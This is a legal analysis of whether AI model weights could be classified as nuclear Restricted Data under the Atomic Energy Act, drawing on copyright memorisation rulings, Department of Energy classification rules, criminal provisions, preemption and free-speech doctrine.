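Leaving the material out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods applied after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models were small and the subject was biology, so the result may not carry over to nuclear physics in a frontier model.

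Evidence of this kind would help a developer in court more than evidence of unlearning, because it suggests that the secret never entered the weights. But a company without a list of the secret facts would have to remove whole subjects, including much of civil nuclear engineering, and might still miss an important sentence in a paper about something else. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers included it in the question, and an agent that can search the web could find such information itself.

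### What courts have decided about copyrighted works

Judges in Munich and London have already ruled on whether weights contain the works used to train them. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and had sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. According to the judgment, published by the Bavarian state's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. GEMA had asked OpenAI's chatbot for each song's lyrics by title, and it had produced recognisable versions. The court concluded that the models contained the lyrics and that this amounted to copying them.

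OpenAI argued that its models hold only patterns learned from all their training text. The court thought it did not matter whether this was called storage or learning, because the model contained the lyrics in a reproducible form. A compressed music file discards much of the original sound and is still a copy. GEMA also did not have to identify a separate block of data, since some image files scatter their information too. The court also thought a copy would count even if only someone with full access to the weights could retrieve it.

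All of this reasoning would help the government. If it were applied to the Atomic Energy Act, it would mean that weights can contain a secret even if no expert can find it in the file and ordinary users have trouble getting it out.

OpenAI also tried to show that a user can make a model appear to have memorised text. Its lawyers gave the chatbot thirteen small puzzles, such as multiplying six by six, and told it to join the answers into a sentence. The result included lines from two German pop songs. The puzzles had supplied the words, so any German speaker could have done the same. The court accepted that users can provoke an output in this way, but found that GEMA's simple requests were very different.

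An expert testing a model for nuclear secrets could unintentionally make the same mistake. Someone who knows the answer may ask a series of leading questions that rule out every alternative, and then credit the model with knowing the answer. For a fair test, the questions must not contain the information the tester is looking for.

The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that some of the evidence consisted of short fragments, including a chorus of 25 words. The objection seems weak, because 25 words in the right order are unlikely to match by coincidence, but it would be serious if the evidence were a single number.

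The same court reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about Suno, a company whose model generates music. According to the court's press release, republished by DATEV, GEMA had entered the lyrics, title and style of each song but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. The model still produced recognisable tunes, which could not have come from the prompts. The order, in Gesetze Bayern (2026), forbids Suno to copy the songs in Germany by storing them in a model "in the form of parameters", another word for weights.

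Neither decision was final when the court issued it. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was appealing, arguing that the court had misunderstood how models work. A case tracker's entry on *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending before the Higher Regional Court.

The High Court in London had ruled the other way a week before the Munich decision against OpenAI, in a suit by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns and features, as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). According to Mondaq, she accepted that an intangible electronic file can be an "article" under British copyright law. But she found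 that exposing the weights to copies during training did not make the model itself a copy.

That December, Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which Getty says does not require an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

The London judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's photographs, while the Munich court found that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics. Both findings are consistent with a rule that weights contain a work if they can reproduce it, but not merely because they were trained on it. Under such a rule, the government would have to show more than the presence of a leaked report in a company's training data.

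The London case also has a parallel to the difference between open and closed models. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, notes that the weights entered Britain only in the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion. The web version's weights stayed on servers abroad, so that version would presumably not infringe even if Getty won its appeal. This difference comes from the rules on importing and distributing an article, not from what the weights contain. Zhang and Henderson's distinction would likewise be easier to defend as a rule about communicating secrets.

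The analogy with copyright has a major limit, because copyright protects the way an author expresses facts, while the Atomic Energy Act restricts the facts themselves. In November 2026 an adviser to the European Union's highest court said, in a case about Google's chatbot, that copyright does not protect the "mere facts" in press articles (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*). His opinion does not bind the court. The Munich court likewise accepted that a model may take bare information from the works it is trained on.

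The European copyright rulings are useful when a model has memorised a secret document, but they offer almost no help when a model has worked out the secret itself. A copyright court can compare two texts, whereas a nuclear official has to decide whether an answer in entirely different words conveys the same fact. Copyright also requires copying, so a songwriter who independently arrives at the same tune has not infringed, but information can be Restricted Data even if someone discovers it independently. The European rulings also do not bind American judges.

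### Whether the same test would classify a physicist

The ability to produce Restricted Data seems to be the wrong test for whether something is Restricted Data. A good physicist can also produce weapons information, given enough time, as those in the Nth Country Experiment did. Under that test, their minds would have been classified before they started, and so would a shelf of physics textbooks next to a computer that could do the calculations, but nobody thinks the Act covers either.

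One reply is that the law controls what people may communicate without classifying the people themselves, whereas weights are an electronic file that anyone can copy, sell or steal, so they fit the department's definition of matter. Free speech law may also treat weights less favourably than a book. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably does not protect them. This reply answers the example of the physicist but not those of the textbooks and the computer, which are also physical objects that anyone can copy or buy.

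A better reply is that a model leaves the user less work. The reader of a textbook has to choose the relevant pages, do the calculations and recognise mistakes, which took the Livermore physicists years. Someone who gets the answer from a model in a minute has done none of this. The difference is real but one of degree, and it will shrink as models make calculation easier for everyone. The Act does not indicate how much work is enough to keep a source of information outside the definition.

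The objection is much weaker if the law counts only facts that a model can reproduce directly from its weights. Under this test, weights would contain a memorised secret or a conclusion stored during training, but not an answer that an agent derives with tools. Similarly, a physicist holds a secret she has memorised but not one she could work out next year. The test fits the word "contains" better than one based on capability, and testers could apply it roughly by limiting the model's tools and reasoning time.

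The drawback is that this reading has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A model that had memorised one leaked number could be classified, while an agent able to design an entire weapon could be legally published if it had to work out the design each time. The government would dislike that result, but it follows from a definition that covers data and not ability. Officials could still treat the agent's answers as Restricted Data once it produced them. To stop a company from publishing the agent's weights before then, they would need a wider reading of "reveals" or a different law.

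## How a developer's weights would be classified and what would follow

An official who decided that a company's weights reveal a weapon secret would still need a procedure for classifying them. The Atomic Energy Act provides very little of that procedure, and most of it is in Part 1045 of the Department of Energy's regulations. The department wrote Part 1045 mainly for agencies and contractors that already handle nuclear secrets. Its provisions are poorly suited to an ordinary AI company, and one of them, read literally, would require the company to submit its weights to the government before publishing them.

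### Who would make the decision

Under the Department of Energy's current rules, the director of the Office of Classification decides whether nuclear information is Restricted Data. The director also issues classification guides, which list secret facts and how secret each one is. Trained staff called derivative classifiers apply the guides to particular reports, drives and files. They can mark a report that repeats a listed fact but cannot classify a new fact. However, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information.

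The department might argue that it can classify the weights without a decision from the Secretary. If the model has stated a fact that a guide already lists, officials could call the fact old government information and the weights new matter that contains it. A derivative classifier could then mark the file like any other copy. The company would reply that it made the weights itself, and that the rule reserves decisions about private work for the Secretary. The wording slightly favours the department, because the rule covers privately generated "information", which the definitions separate from the medium that holds it. But the company's reading better explains why the rule keeps such decisions away from junior officials. If the model had devised something new, as Silex Systems did, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would clearly have to sign the decision.

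Sometimes the facts in a model's answer are secret only in combination. Part 1045 allows officials to classify a large number of unclassified pieces of information if their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. Officials never mark separate portions of matter that they classify this way, so for weights they would not have to find the particular numbers that hold a secret, which engineers cannot reliably do. A developer could object that nobody selected or arranged anything, because the training text came from the web in bulk. That objection is fair for the training data but weaker for a finished answer, because the model has selected the information in it.

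A weights file would take the classification level of the most sensitive information in it. Restricted Data can be Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its release would do. If a model could output one Top Secret fact and ten thousand harmless ones, officials would have to protect the whole file as Top Secret.

Part 1045 also forbids officials from classifying information to restrain competition, hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. An open-weight developer might rely on this rule if the department classified its model but left a closed competitor containing the same information on the market. The developer would need evidence of the officials' motives, since the department could answer that the open model was more dangerous.

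### Whether a developer must submit its weights

Part 1045 applies to any person, including a corporation, who generates matter that "potentially contains" Restricted Data. Anyone who intends to release such matter publicly must first have the department review it. If the holder does not intend to release it, a derivative classifier must still review it. Until the review is complete, the holder must protect the matter at the highest level it might require.

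Taken literally, these provisions cover every developer of a capable language model. Weights trained on much of the web potentially contain a nuclear secret, because the company cannot rule it out. The company would therefore have to secure the weights before anyone had found a secret in them. Keeping the model closed would not avoid a review, because the company would then need a derivative classifier to examine weights it never meant to publish.

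The earlier rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data Information*, required an authorised holder to submit information only if the holder believed it might be Restricted Data. The department removed the reference to belief in 2018, explaining that a holder's belief might be unreliable. A developer therefore cannot avoid the current duty by sincerely believing that its model is harmless.

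But the Department of Energy probably did not intend the rule to reach so far. When it issued the rule in 2018, it had to assess the effect on small businesses. It said the rule applied to federal agencies and to a "very small" number of private entities with access to Restricted Data, such as holders of access permits and companies working on isotope separation. It also said the rule did not contain a collection of information needing White House approval. Neither statement fits a general duty on technology companies to submit their products for inspection. A judge would normally give the text of the rule more weight than these explanations, but they would help a company that had received no warning.

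The penalties in Part 1045 are also weak. The rule mentions civil and criminal penalties only for conduct that causes information to be misclassified. For other violations it provides administrative sanctions, such as a reprimand or dismissal, which have little effect on a company outside the system. The Act's own penalties and court orders matter much more.

No developer has announced that it submitted weights for this review. A cautious lawyer could ask the director of classification whether the duty applies. Anyone may write to the director with a question about the rules, and the director must make every effort to answer within 60 days. Asking whether the department regards language models as matter that potentially contains Restricted Data would reveal no secret, and the director could answer without commenting on any particular model.

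### Notice, appeal and the future of the rules

After the Secretary classifies private information, the department must publish a notice in the Federal Register. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the notice need not give any details, and it must protect both national security and the private party's interests. The SILEX notice did this by mentioning only "certain elements" of the process. This would be harder for an AI model because so few companies train frontier models. Journalists and foreign governments could identify the company even if the notice didn't name it, particularly if the company withdrew a model that week.

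The Secretary has no deadline, but the director does when an agency asks about information that no guide covers. The director has 30 days to check whether existing guidance applies and 90 days from receipt to report a decision on anything new. The agency must protect the material as at least Secret Restricted Data while it waits. A private company has no agency to forward its request, so it could have to treat its main product as a secret indefinitely.

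The company might also not be told the reasons for the decision. Until the 2018 revision, officials had to be able to justify each decision and prepare a public version of the justification. The department dropped this requirement, reasoning that the criteria in the rule already supply the rationale. A company that disagreed would have to guess which criteria had persuaded the Secretary.

"Any person with access" to Restricted Data can file a formal challenge. The agency that receives it must respond within 60 days, and the challenger can appeal to the director of classification and then to the director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security. A developer without cleared staff probably does not qualify, even though it holds the weights. If it did, an official who works for the Secretary would have to decide whether to overrule the Secretary.

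Anyone may instead propose that the department declassify information. The proposal must describe that information, which is difficult for a company that does not know which of its model's answers are secret. The department also has no deadline for deciding, so a company that needed a decision before its model became obsolete would have to go to court.

These rules may eventually expire. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued that May, would have ended Part 1045 and the regulations on access permits after five years unless the Secretary extended them. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after critical comments but left an identical proposal pending, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's briefing *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the regulations expired, developers would still be subject to the Act and its broad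 definition, but they would lose both the rule against classifying information whose need for secrecy is in significant doubt and the requirement for the Secretary's signature.

### Criminal penalties

The Act's criminal provisions depend mainly on what a person did with Restricted Data and what that person intended or knew. Sections 224 to 227 create these offences:

| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty in the section |
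|---|---|---|---|
| 224(a) | Communicating the data to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, or a shorter term, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| 224(b) | Communicating the data to anyone | Reason to believe someone will use the data in either of those ways | 10 years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both |
| 225 | Acquiring the data | Same intent as in 224(a) | Life in prison, or a shorter term, a $100,000 fine, or both |
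| 226 | Removing, altering or destroying certain nuclear records | Same intent as in 224(a) | Life in prison, or a shorter term, a $20,000 fine, or both |
| 227 | Disclosure to an unauthorised person by current or former federal staff, contractors, licensees or their employees | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are restricted | A $12,500 fine |

The fines are trivial for a large AI company, although a later general law lets courts fine an organisation up to $500,000 for a felony, or more if it profited greatly from the crime. The threat of prison for an executive or engineer would matter far more.

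Section 224, codified as *Communication of Restricted Data*, covers people who "lawfully or unlawfully" hold items such as documents, plans, models or information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. Congress presumably meant physical models, since it wrote the section in 1954. But "involving or incorporating" looks broader than the department's phrase "contains or reveals", so a prosecutor might need to show only that the weights incorporated a little Restricted Data, rather than that they were Restricted Data themselves.

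Section 224(b) matters most for most developers, because few would intend to injure the United States. It requires only reason to believe that "such data will be utilized" for harm or for a foreign nation's advantage, and that nation does not have to be an enemy. A developer that publishes weights worldwide, knowing that they contain a usable weapon secret, would struggle to argue that no foreign government would benefit.

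Public warnings by a developer could help to prove this knowledge. As an example, Zhang and Henderson cite a statement from October 2024 in which Anthropic recalled warning that frontier models might pose cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks within two to three years. The company said it now believed it was substantially closer to such risks. A prosecutor could use the statement to show that Anthropic took the danger seriously and was not surprised by it.

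By itself, though, the statement would be poor evidence. It covers a whole industry and several kinds of weapon, while section 224(b) is about particular data and what someone will do with them. A company can expect future models to be dangerous without knowing that today's model contains a particular secret. Using general warnings as evidence would also punish companies for being candid and give them a reason to stop publishing risk assessments. A specific message from government testers, or an internal test in which the model produced a convincing weapon design, would be much stronger evidence.

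Section 227 (*Disclosure of Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code) is less well known but could apply to more of the industry. It covers employees of any federal agency's contractors, even if they don't believe the disclosure will do harm. Several leading AI developers have such contracts. If officials told an engineer at one of them that its commercial model contained Restricted Data, and the engineer knowingly gave the weights to an uncleared colleague, that alone might be an offence. The section refers to "any Restricted Data", so a prosecutor could argue that the data need not have come from the contract.

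People who only download the weights would face much less legal risk. Under the U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data*, acquiring the data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A student who downloads a model to write essays has no such intent. A company that deleted dangerous weights, or retrained them to remove a secret, would not commit the offence in section 226 if its aim was safety.

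### Injunctions and subpoenas

Prosecuting a developer after release would not keep the weights secret, so the government would probably try to stop the release first. Section 232 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction when the Department of Energy judges that someone is about to violate the Act. The government used this power against *The Progressive*.

Section 232 also covers violations of regulations made under the Act, so the duty to submit weights matters more than the sanctions in Part 1045 suggest. If a developer planned to publish weights without a review, the government could ask a judge to stop it for that reason alone. The government would have to prove only that the file potentially contained a secret. The developer could argue that the duty does not apply to uncleared companies, but its release would be on hold in the meantime.

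Before going to court, officials would want to know more about the model. Zhang and Henderson write that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer suspected of disclosing nuclear information, in order to evaluate its model's outputs. Section 161(c) of the Act supports their view, since it allows subpoenas for testimony and documents in investigations connected with enforcing the Act.

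The subpoena power matters because NNSA's tests depend on developers' cooperation. A subpoena could obtain records of the training data, internal test results and employees' messages about nuclear risks. The government could also argue that the weights are a document because they are an electronic file, and it could run its own tests on a copy. It is less clear that officials could make a company build a version without safeguards or run experiments for them, because the section covers only testimony and documents. If the company refused, the government would need a court order, and the company could ask the judge to narrow the demand.

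### What handling the weights would involve

If the company loses these arguments and the weights become Secret Restricted Data, section 145 of the Act would generally require a background investigation before a person may have access. The department normally grants the clearance for this level, called Q, only to American citizens. Most of the engineers who built the model would therefore lose access to it immediately. Some could regain access after months of checks, but many foreign employees could not.

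The company would also have to remove the file from its ordinary servers, because it could keep Secret Restricted Data only in facilities and on computers that the government had approved. Officials would examine any foreign ownership before approving a company. The same requirements would apply to the cloud provider whose technicians maintain the machines. Data centres abroad would have to delete their copies, since the Act allows the government to share Restricted Data with other countries only under formal agreements for cooperation.

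The company would then need to find every related file. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, throughout a training run, and make compressed versions that are cheaper to run. Customers may have paid for versions trained further on their own documents. Any of these could reveal the same secret, except checkpoints saved before the model learned it. Someone would have to test each version or treat them all as secret.

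An access permit would solve few of these problems. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* on permits cover people who need Restricted Data "applicable to civil uses" of atomic energy. A company whose model had devised an enrichment method might fit that description, as the centrifuge companies of the 1960s did, but a chatbot developer has no civil use for facts about a bomb's internal design. A classified government contract could also lead to clearances and approved facilities, but the work would then be for the government rather than the public.

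Classifying the weights would end the developer's service to the public. Customers could in principle still receive harmless answers, because an unclassified recipe does not become secret when a classified file produces it. But Part 1045 requires someone with the right authority to review output from a classified system that is marked as Restricted Data, unless it is a properly marked working paper, and even working papers need review before they leave the group that produced them. The department would be very unlikely to let a model containing weapon secrets send unreviewed text to the public. A reviewer who spent one minute on each answer could check 480 in an eight-hour day, so a service producing a million answers a day would need about 2,080 reviewers. Software could do some of the work, but the department would have to trust it with nuclear secrets.

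### Weights already inside the weapons complex

Commercial weights have already entered the nuclear weapons laboratories. Under its January 2025 agreement with the laboratories, OpenAI was to work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Los Alamos planned to put Venado on a classified network, where scientists from all three weapons laboratories could share it.

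OpenAI's copy of such a model can stay unclassified even though an identical copy runs inside a classified network. Officials protect the laboratory's copy because secret questions and data pass through the same machine. If Los Alamos trained its copy further on weapon reports, officials would treat the new weights as Restricted Data. OpenAI could not take them back to improve its commercial products, so a developer would need to agree in advance on who owns such a version.

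NNSA's new cloud is an example of approved hosting. On 30 June 2026, NNSA announced that it had set up the system with Amazon Web Services to connect its laboratories, factories and other sites, which will use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis up to the level of Secret Restricted Data. A commercial cloud provider can therefore meet the department's requirements, though in this case it did so for a government customer and a limited group of cleared users. The announcement does not indicate that the system could hold a Top Secret model or serve the public.

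The cloud will also run NNSA's first work for the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order requires the Department of Energy to build a platform for training scientific AI models on federal data, subject to classification rules. According to FedScoop, Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, described his part of the mission as "to run the dark side of that".

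NNSA did not say in the announcement what its first Genesis work would be or whether it would include training a model on Restricted Data. The authorisation allows the cloud to process such data, and training is one kind of processing. If NNSA does train a model this way, officials will routinely classify the weights, and their decision will be weak evidence of how they would treat a private model trained on the public web.

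### The same discovery before and after release

The procedure would lead to very different results depending on where the weights were when officials found the secret. Suppose NNSA's experts question the company's model and it repeatedly gives them a weapon fact listed in a classification guide, though their questions contain no hint of it. The company might offer the model only through its own servers, or it might have published the weights a month earlier, and people in a hundred countries might have already downloaded them.

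If the model is closed, NNSA would first secure its own test records. Officials would then contact the company, preferably through an employee whose clearance allows them to be told which fact is involved. They would probably start with a request. The company could block answers on the whole subject that day and limit its staff's access to the weights. These steps would take hours, whereas the Secretary's decision might take months.

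The company would have good reasons to cooperate. After the warning, it could no longer claim ignorance if it kept giving customers the fact, and a public dispute would frighten them. It could train a replacement without the text that seemed to be the source of the fact, ask NNSA to test it, and move customers over. It might then hand the old weights to the department or delete them under supervision. If this went smoothly, the Secretary might never classify the weights, and the public might learn only that the company had retired a model early.

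If the company refused, the Secretary could sign a determination and the Attorney General could ask for an injunction. The government would have a real chance of protecting the secret, because all the copies would be on servers belonging to the company and its cloud provider. The company would have a strong reason to fight, since it would lose a product that might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Like the editors of The Progressive, it would need lawyers with security clearances to read the evidence.

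For the published model, the same steps achieve much less. The company can remove the file from its hosting site, and officials can ask other American sites to do the same. A court could order the company not to publish the weights again. But nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, and foreign holders have little reason to obey an American judge. Most American holders would have committed no crime by downloading the file. Someone who knew about the secret and then posted another copy could face charges under section 224(b).

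A formal decision might make matters worse. A month after release, the weights may be on a million computers, but perhaps nobody has asked the model the right question or recognised the answer. Foreign weapons laboratories would learn from a notice in the Federal Register that there was something to look for. Officials might reasonably decide to say nothing, let newer models replace this one, and privately warn the company about its next release. The "no comment" policy would encourage this.

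Releasing the weights worldwide would not by itself declassify the secret they contain, but Part 1045 requires officials to consider declassifying it if the disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible". A model's answer has little authority because models often invent facts and a reader cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake. Officials could therefore keep the secret classified while millions of people unknowingly held a file containing it, but they could not enforce the law against all of them.

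The company's criminal risk in this version depends on what it knew when it published the weights. Prosecutors would have trouble proving "reason to believe" if NNSA had never tested the model and the company's own tests had found nothing, but they would have a much stronger case if NNSA had warned the company beforehand.

### Whether the Act displaces state law

Zhang and Henderson also argue that the Act may prevent states from regulating nuclear risks from AI. Their example is SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. The bill would have made developers liable if their models enabled mass casualties through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It excluded information that ordinary people could easily find elsewhere, so its nuclear part would have applied mainly to the kind of information that is secret under the Act.

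Under the doctrine of field preemption, states may not regulate a subject if Congress has occupied the whole field, even when state and federal law do not conflict. Congress can prevent this with a savings clause, which preserves state law. Zhang and Henderson write that the Act has no such clause, and that the federal government may therefore already have exclusive authority over nuclear information risks.

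Section 274 of the Act, which Congress added in 1959, allows states to take over some regulation of radioactive materials. Subsection (k) preserves their authority to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". Because the subsection begins "Nothing in this section", it only prevents section 274 from limiting the states. It would not protect a state law about AI models from the Act's separate provisions on Restricted Data, even if that law had nothing to do with radiation hazards. Zhang and Henderson are right that the Act has no clause preserving state laws on nuclear secrets, but if they mean that it nowhere preserves state authority, they are wrong.

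The Supreme Court has usually read the Act's effect on state law narrowly. *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983) concerned a California law that banned new nuclear power stations until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Court agreed that Congress had reserved nuclear safety for federal regulators, but it upheld the ban because California's purpose was economic. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it held that the Act did not bar punitive damages under state law for a worker's contamination with plutonium, even though the state could not have regulated the plant's safety directly.

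Later cases reached the same result. *English v. General Electric* (1990) allowed a laboratory technician who had reported safety violations to sue her employer for emotional distress. The Court explained that a state law enters the reserved field only if it has a direct and substantial effect on decisions about radiation safety. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining. Three of the six justices in the majority refused to examine whether fear of radiation had secretly motivated the legislators.

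*Silkwood* is the closest of these cases to SB 1047's liability provisions, since both concern payment for past harm. But the Court relied partly on evidence that Congress expected people injured by radiation to sue under state law, and there is no similar evidence about injuries from leaked weapon secrets. All four cases also concern physical activities, such as mining uranium and running a plant, which states have traditionally regulated in other ways, whereas protecting military secrets has never been a state responsibility.

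A better precedent for Zhang and Henderson is *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956), which their post does not discuss. Pennsylvania had convicted a Communist organiser of sedition against the United States, but the state's supreme court reversed the conviction. The US Supreme Court upheld the reversal because Congress had legislated thoroughly on the subject, the national interest was dominant, and state prosecutions might interfere with federal ones. All three reasons apply to nuclear secrets, and the Act reserves prosecutions for the Attorney General. If a state made it a crime to release a model that revealed weapon designs, its prosecutor would have to prove in open court that the designs were accurate, something federal officials try never to confirm.

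State laws that require safety planning are much less vulnerable. In 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help in making nuclear weapons. The law does not define which nuclear information is secret or forbid anyone to communicate it. Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect national security or comply with federal law.

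SB 53 could still conflict with the Act, because it requires developers to report serious safety incidents to California's emergency services office. If a model had produced Restricted Data, a full account might contain that data, which the company could not lawfully give to officials without clearances. The company could report that an incident had occurred and leave out the technical details, unless the Department of Energy regarded the incident itself as classified. It could not use the Act to withhold a report about a biological or chemical weapon.

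## How a court would review the classification of weights

Suppose the Department of Energy tells an AI company that its weights are Restricted Data, and the company sues. The judge would first check whether the department had made a final decision, because courts normally review only those. A determination signed by the Secretary of Energy would probably qualify, but a telephone warning, like the one the editors of *The Progressive* received in 1979, probably would not. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Supreme Court let companies challenge an official finding that their land contained protected wetlands before anyone had fined them, because they risked penalties if they went ahead with their plans. An AI company that received a signed determination about its weights would face the same kind of risk.

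### Whether a 1954 definition reaches a general-purpose model

For forty years, a judge who found the Act's definition ambiguous would have accepted any reasonable reading by the department. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the law was new. The department has no long-standing view about commercial model weights.

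The department would have more influence over factual questions than legal ones. In section 142, Congress directed it to determine which data can be published without undue risk, and under *Loper Bright* judges respect authority that Congress has expressly given an agency to decide something. A judge would be unlikely to overrule weapons experts on whether a particular fact describes bomb design, or how much it would help an adversary. But the judge would decide independently whether a file that can generate that fact is "data concerning" bomb design, because that is a legal question. The department could also cite its own rule on matter that "contains or reveals" a secret. Courts sometimes still defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation, but a regulation cannot cover more than the Act allows.

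The company would probably also rely on the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly authorised it. The Court was especially suspicious because the agency had found the power in an old and rarely used provision. The company would argue that the department is likewise claiming such a power under a 1954 law, and that its reading would let officials decide which language models Americans may publish.

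Mark and Scher conclude that, because of this doctrine, Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for AI models. That is probably right for a general licensing scheme. The department would be claiming much less authority if it classified one model that had stated one protected weapon fact, and protecting such facts is the Act's central purpose. The department could add that it already classifies the weapons laboratories' own simulation programs, so applying the Act to software is not new.

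Courts have also not settled how far the doctrine applies to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a 2025 concurrence that the Court had never applied it there. But in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices used it against the President's emergency tariffs, which the government had presented as a matter of foreign affairs.

In March 2025 the Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold a federal rule that treated certain kits of gun parts as firearms, as Tom's Hardware recounts in *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*. By analogy, the government could describe weights as a kit from which a user assembles a secret. However, the gun statute expressly covers a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and the Atomic Energy Act has no similar wording. Judges also prefer a narrow reading of a statute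 when a broad one would raise serious constitutional doubts, as it would here.

The government's claim of authority to classify the weights seems slightly stronger than the company's challenge if the model outputs a listed fact directly and the decision covers only that model. The company would have the better case if its model could produce the fact only by running other programs, or if the department's reasoning would apply to every model that is good at physics.

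### Whether weights are speech

If the judge finds that the Act covers the weights, the company would argue that the First Amendment protects their release. In a 2024 comment to the Commerce Department, the Center for Democracy and Technology and its co-signatories warned that limits on open models would have to satisfy the First Amendment (CDT 2024). The argument comes from cases about ordinary software, mostly cases about source code, the text that programmers write and read.

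Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish the program or his paper about it because export rules covered encryption. He sued and won. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that his source code was speech because cryptographers use code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

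The panel did not decide whether object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, was also protected. This matters because weights resemble object code more than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, correctly describes the question as left open, though Mark and Scher write that the panel denied object code protection. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before it could. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding, even in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters.

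Other appeals courts adopted its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that encryption source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that a judge should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

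*United States v. Alavi* (2008) is closer to the nuclear industry. Mohammad Alavi, a former engineer at an Arizona nuclear power station, faced charges of taking the plant's training simulation software to Iran. The trial judge rejected his defence that the software was speech, treating the export of a working program as functional rather than expressive. The case suggests that judges will be unsympathetic to free speech claims about nuclear software. But Alavi had taken his employer's software to a country under American sanctions, whereas the company made its own model and wants to publish it.

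The most important recent decision is *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let a 3D printer make a working pistol, and New Jersey made it a crime to send them to residents who are not licensed manufacturers. Judge Krause wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because it had not explained how anyone used its files to express anything, and it had declined the trial judge's invitation to add those facts.

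Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances, because the judges accepted that some code is speech. An AI developer could avoid Defense Distributed's mistake by publishing its weights with a research paper and showing that scientists study the numbers themselves to learn how models work. That would be evidence of expressive use, though the government would reply that most people who download weights only want to run them.

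The law may soon change. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court ordered it to do so by 26 October (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). A single justice can prompt such an order, so it is only a modest sign of interest. The Court did not reject the petition in its *Order List* (2026) of 16 November.

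Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not its weights. Engineers learn the algorithms at university, write them in a readable programming language and discuss them, whereas nobody discusses a trillion weights one by one. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design is partly expressive, although the First Amendment doesn't protect its lift shafts and fire exits.

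Rozenshtein, a law professor, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people use weights for. A programmer can read the source code of a toy model, but even an expert cannot read its weights. People distribute weights mainly so that machines can run them. He borrows an argument against *Junger* from Orin Kerr, another law professor. Kerr pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the padlock, and that if this made the padlock speech, everything would be speech.

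Rozenshtein also considers whether weights could be protected as scientific data, such as the output of a seismograph, which is just as hard to read. He rejects the comparison because weights serve mainly as part of a computer's instructions rather than as a description of the world.

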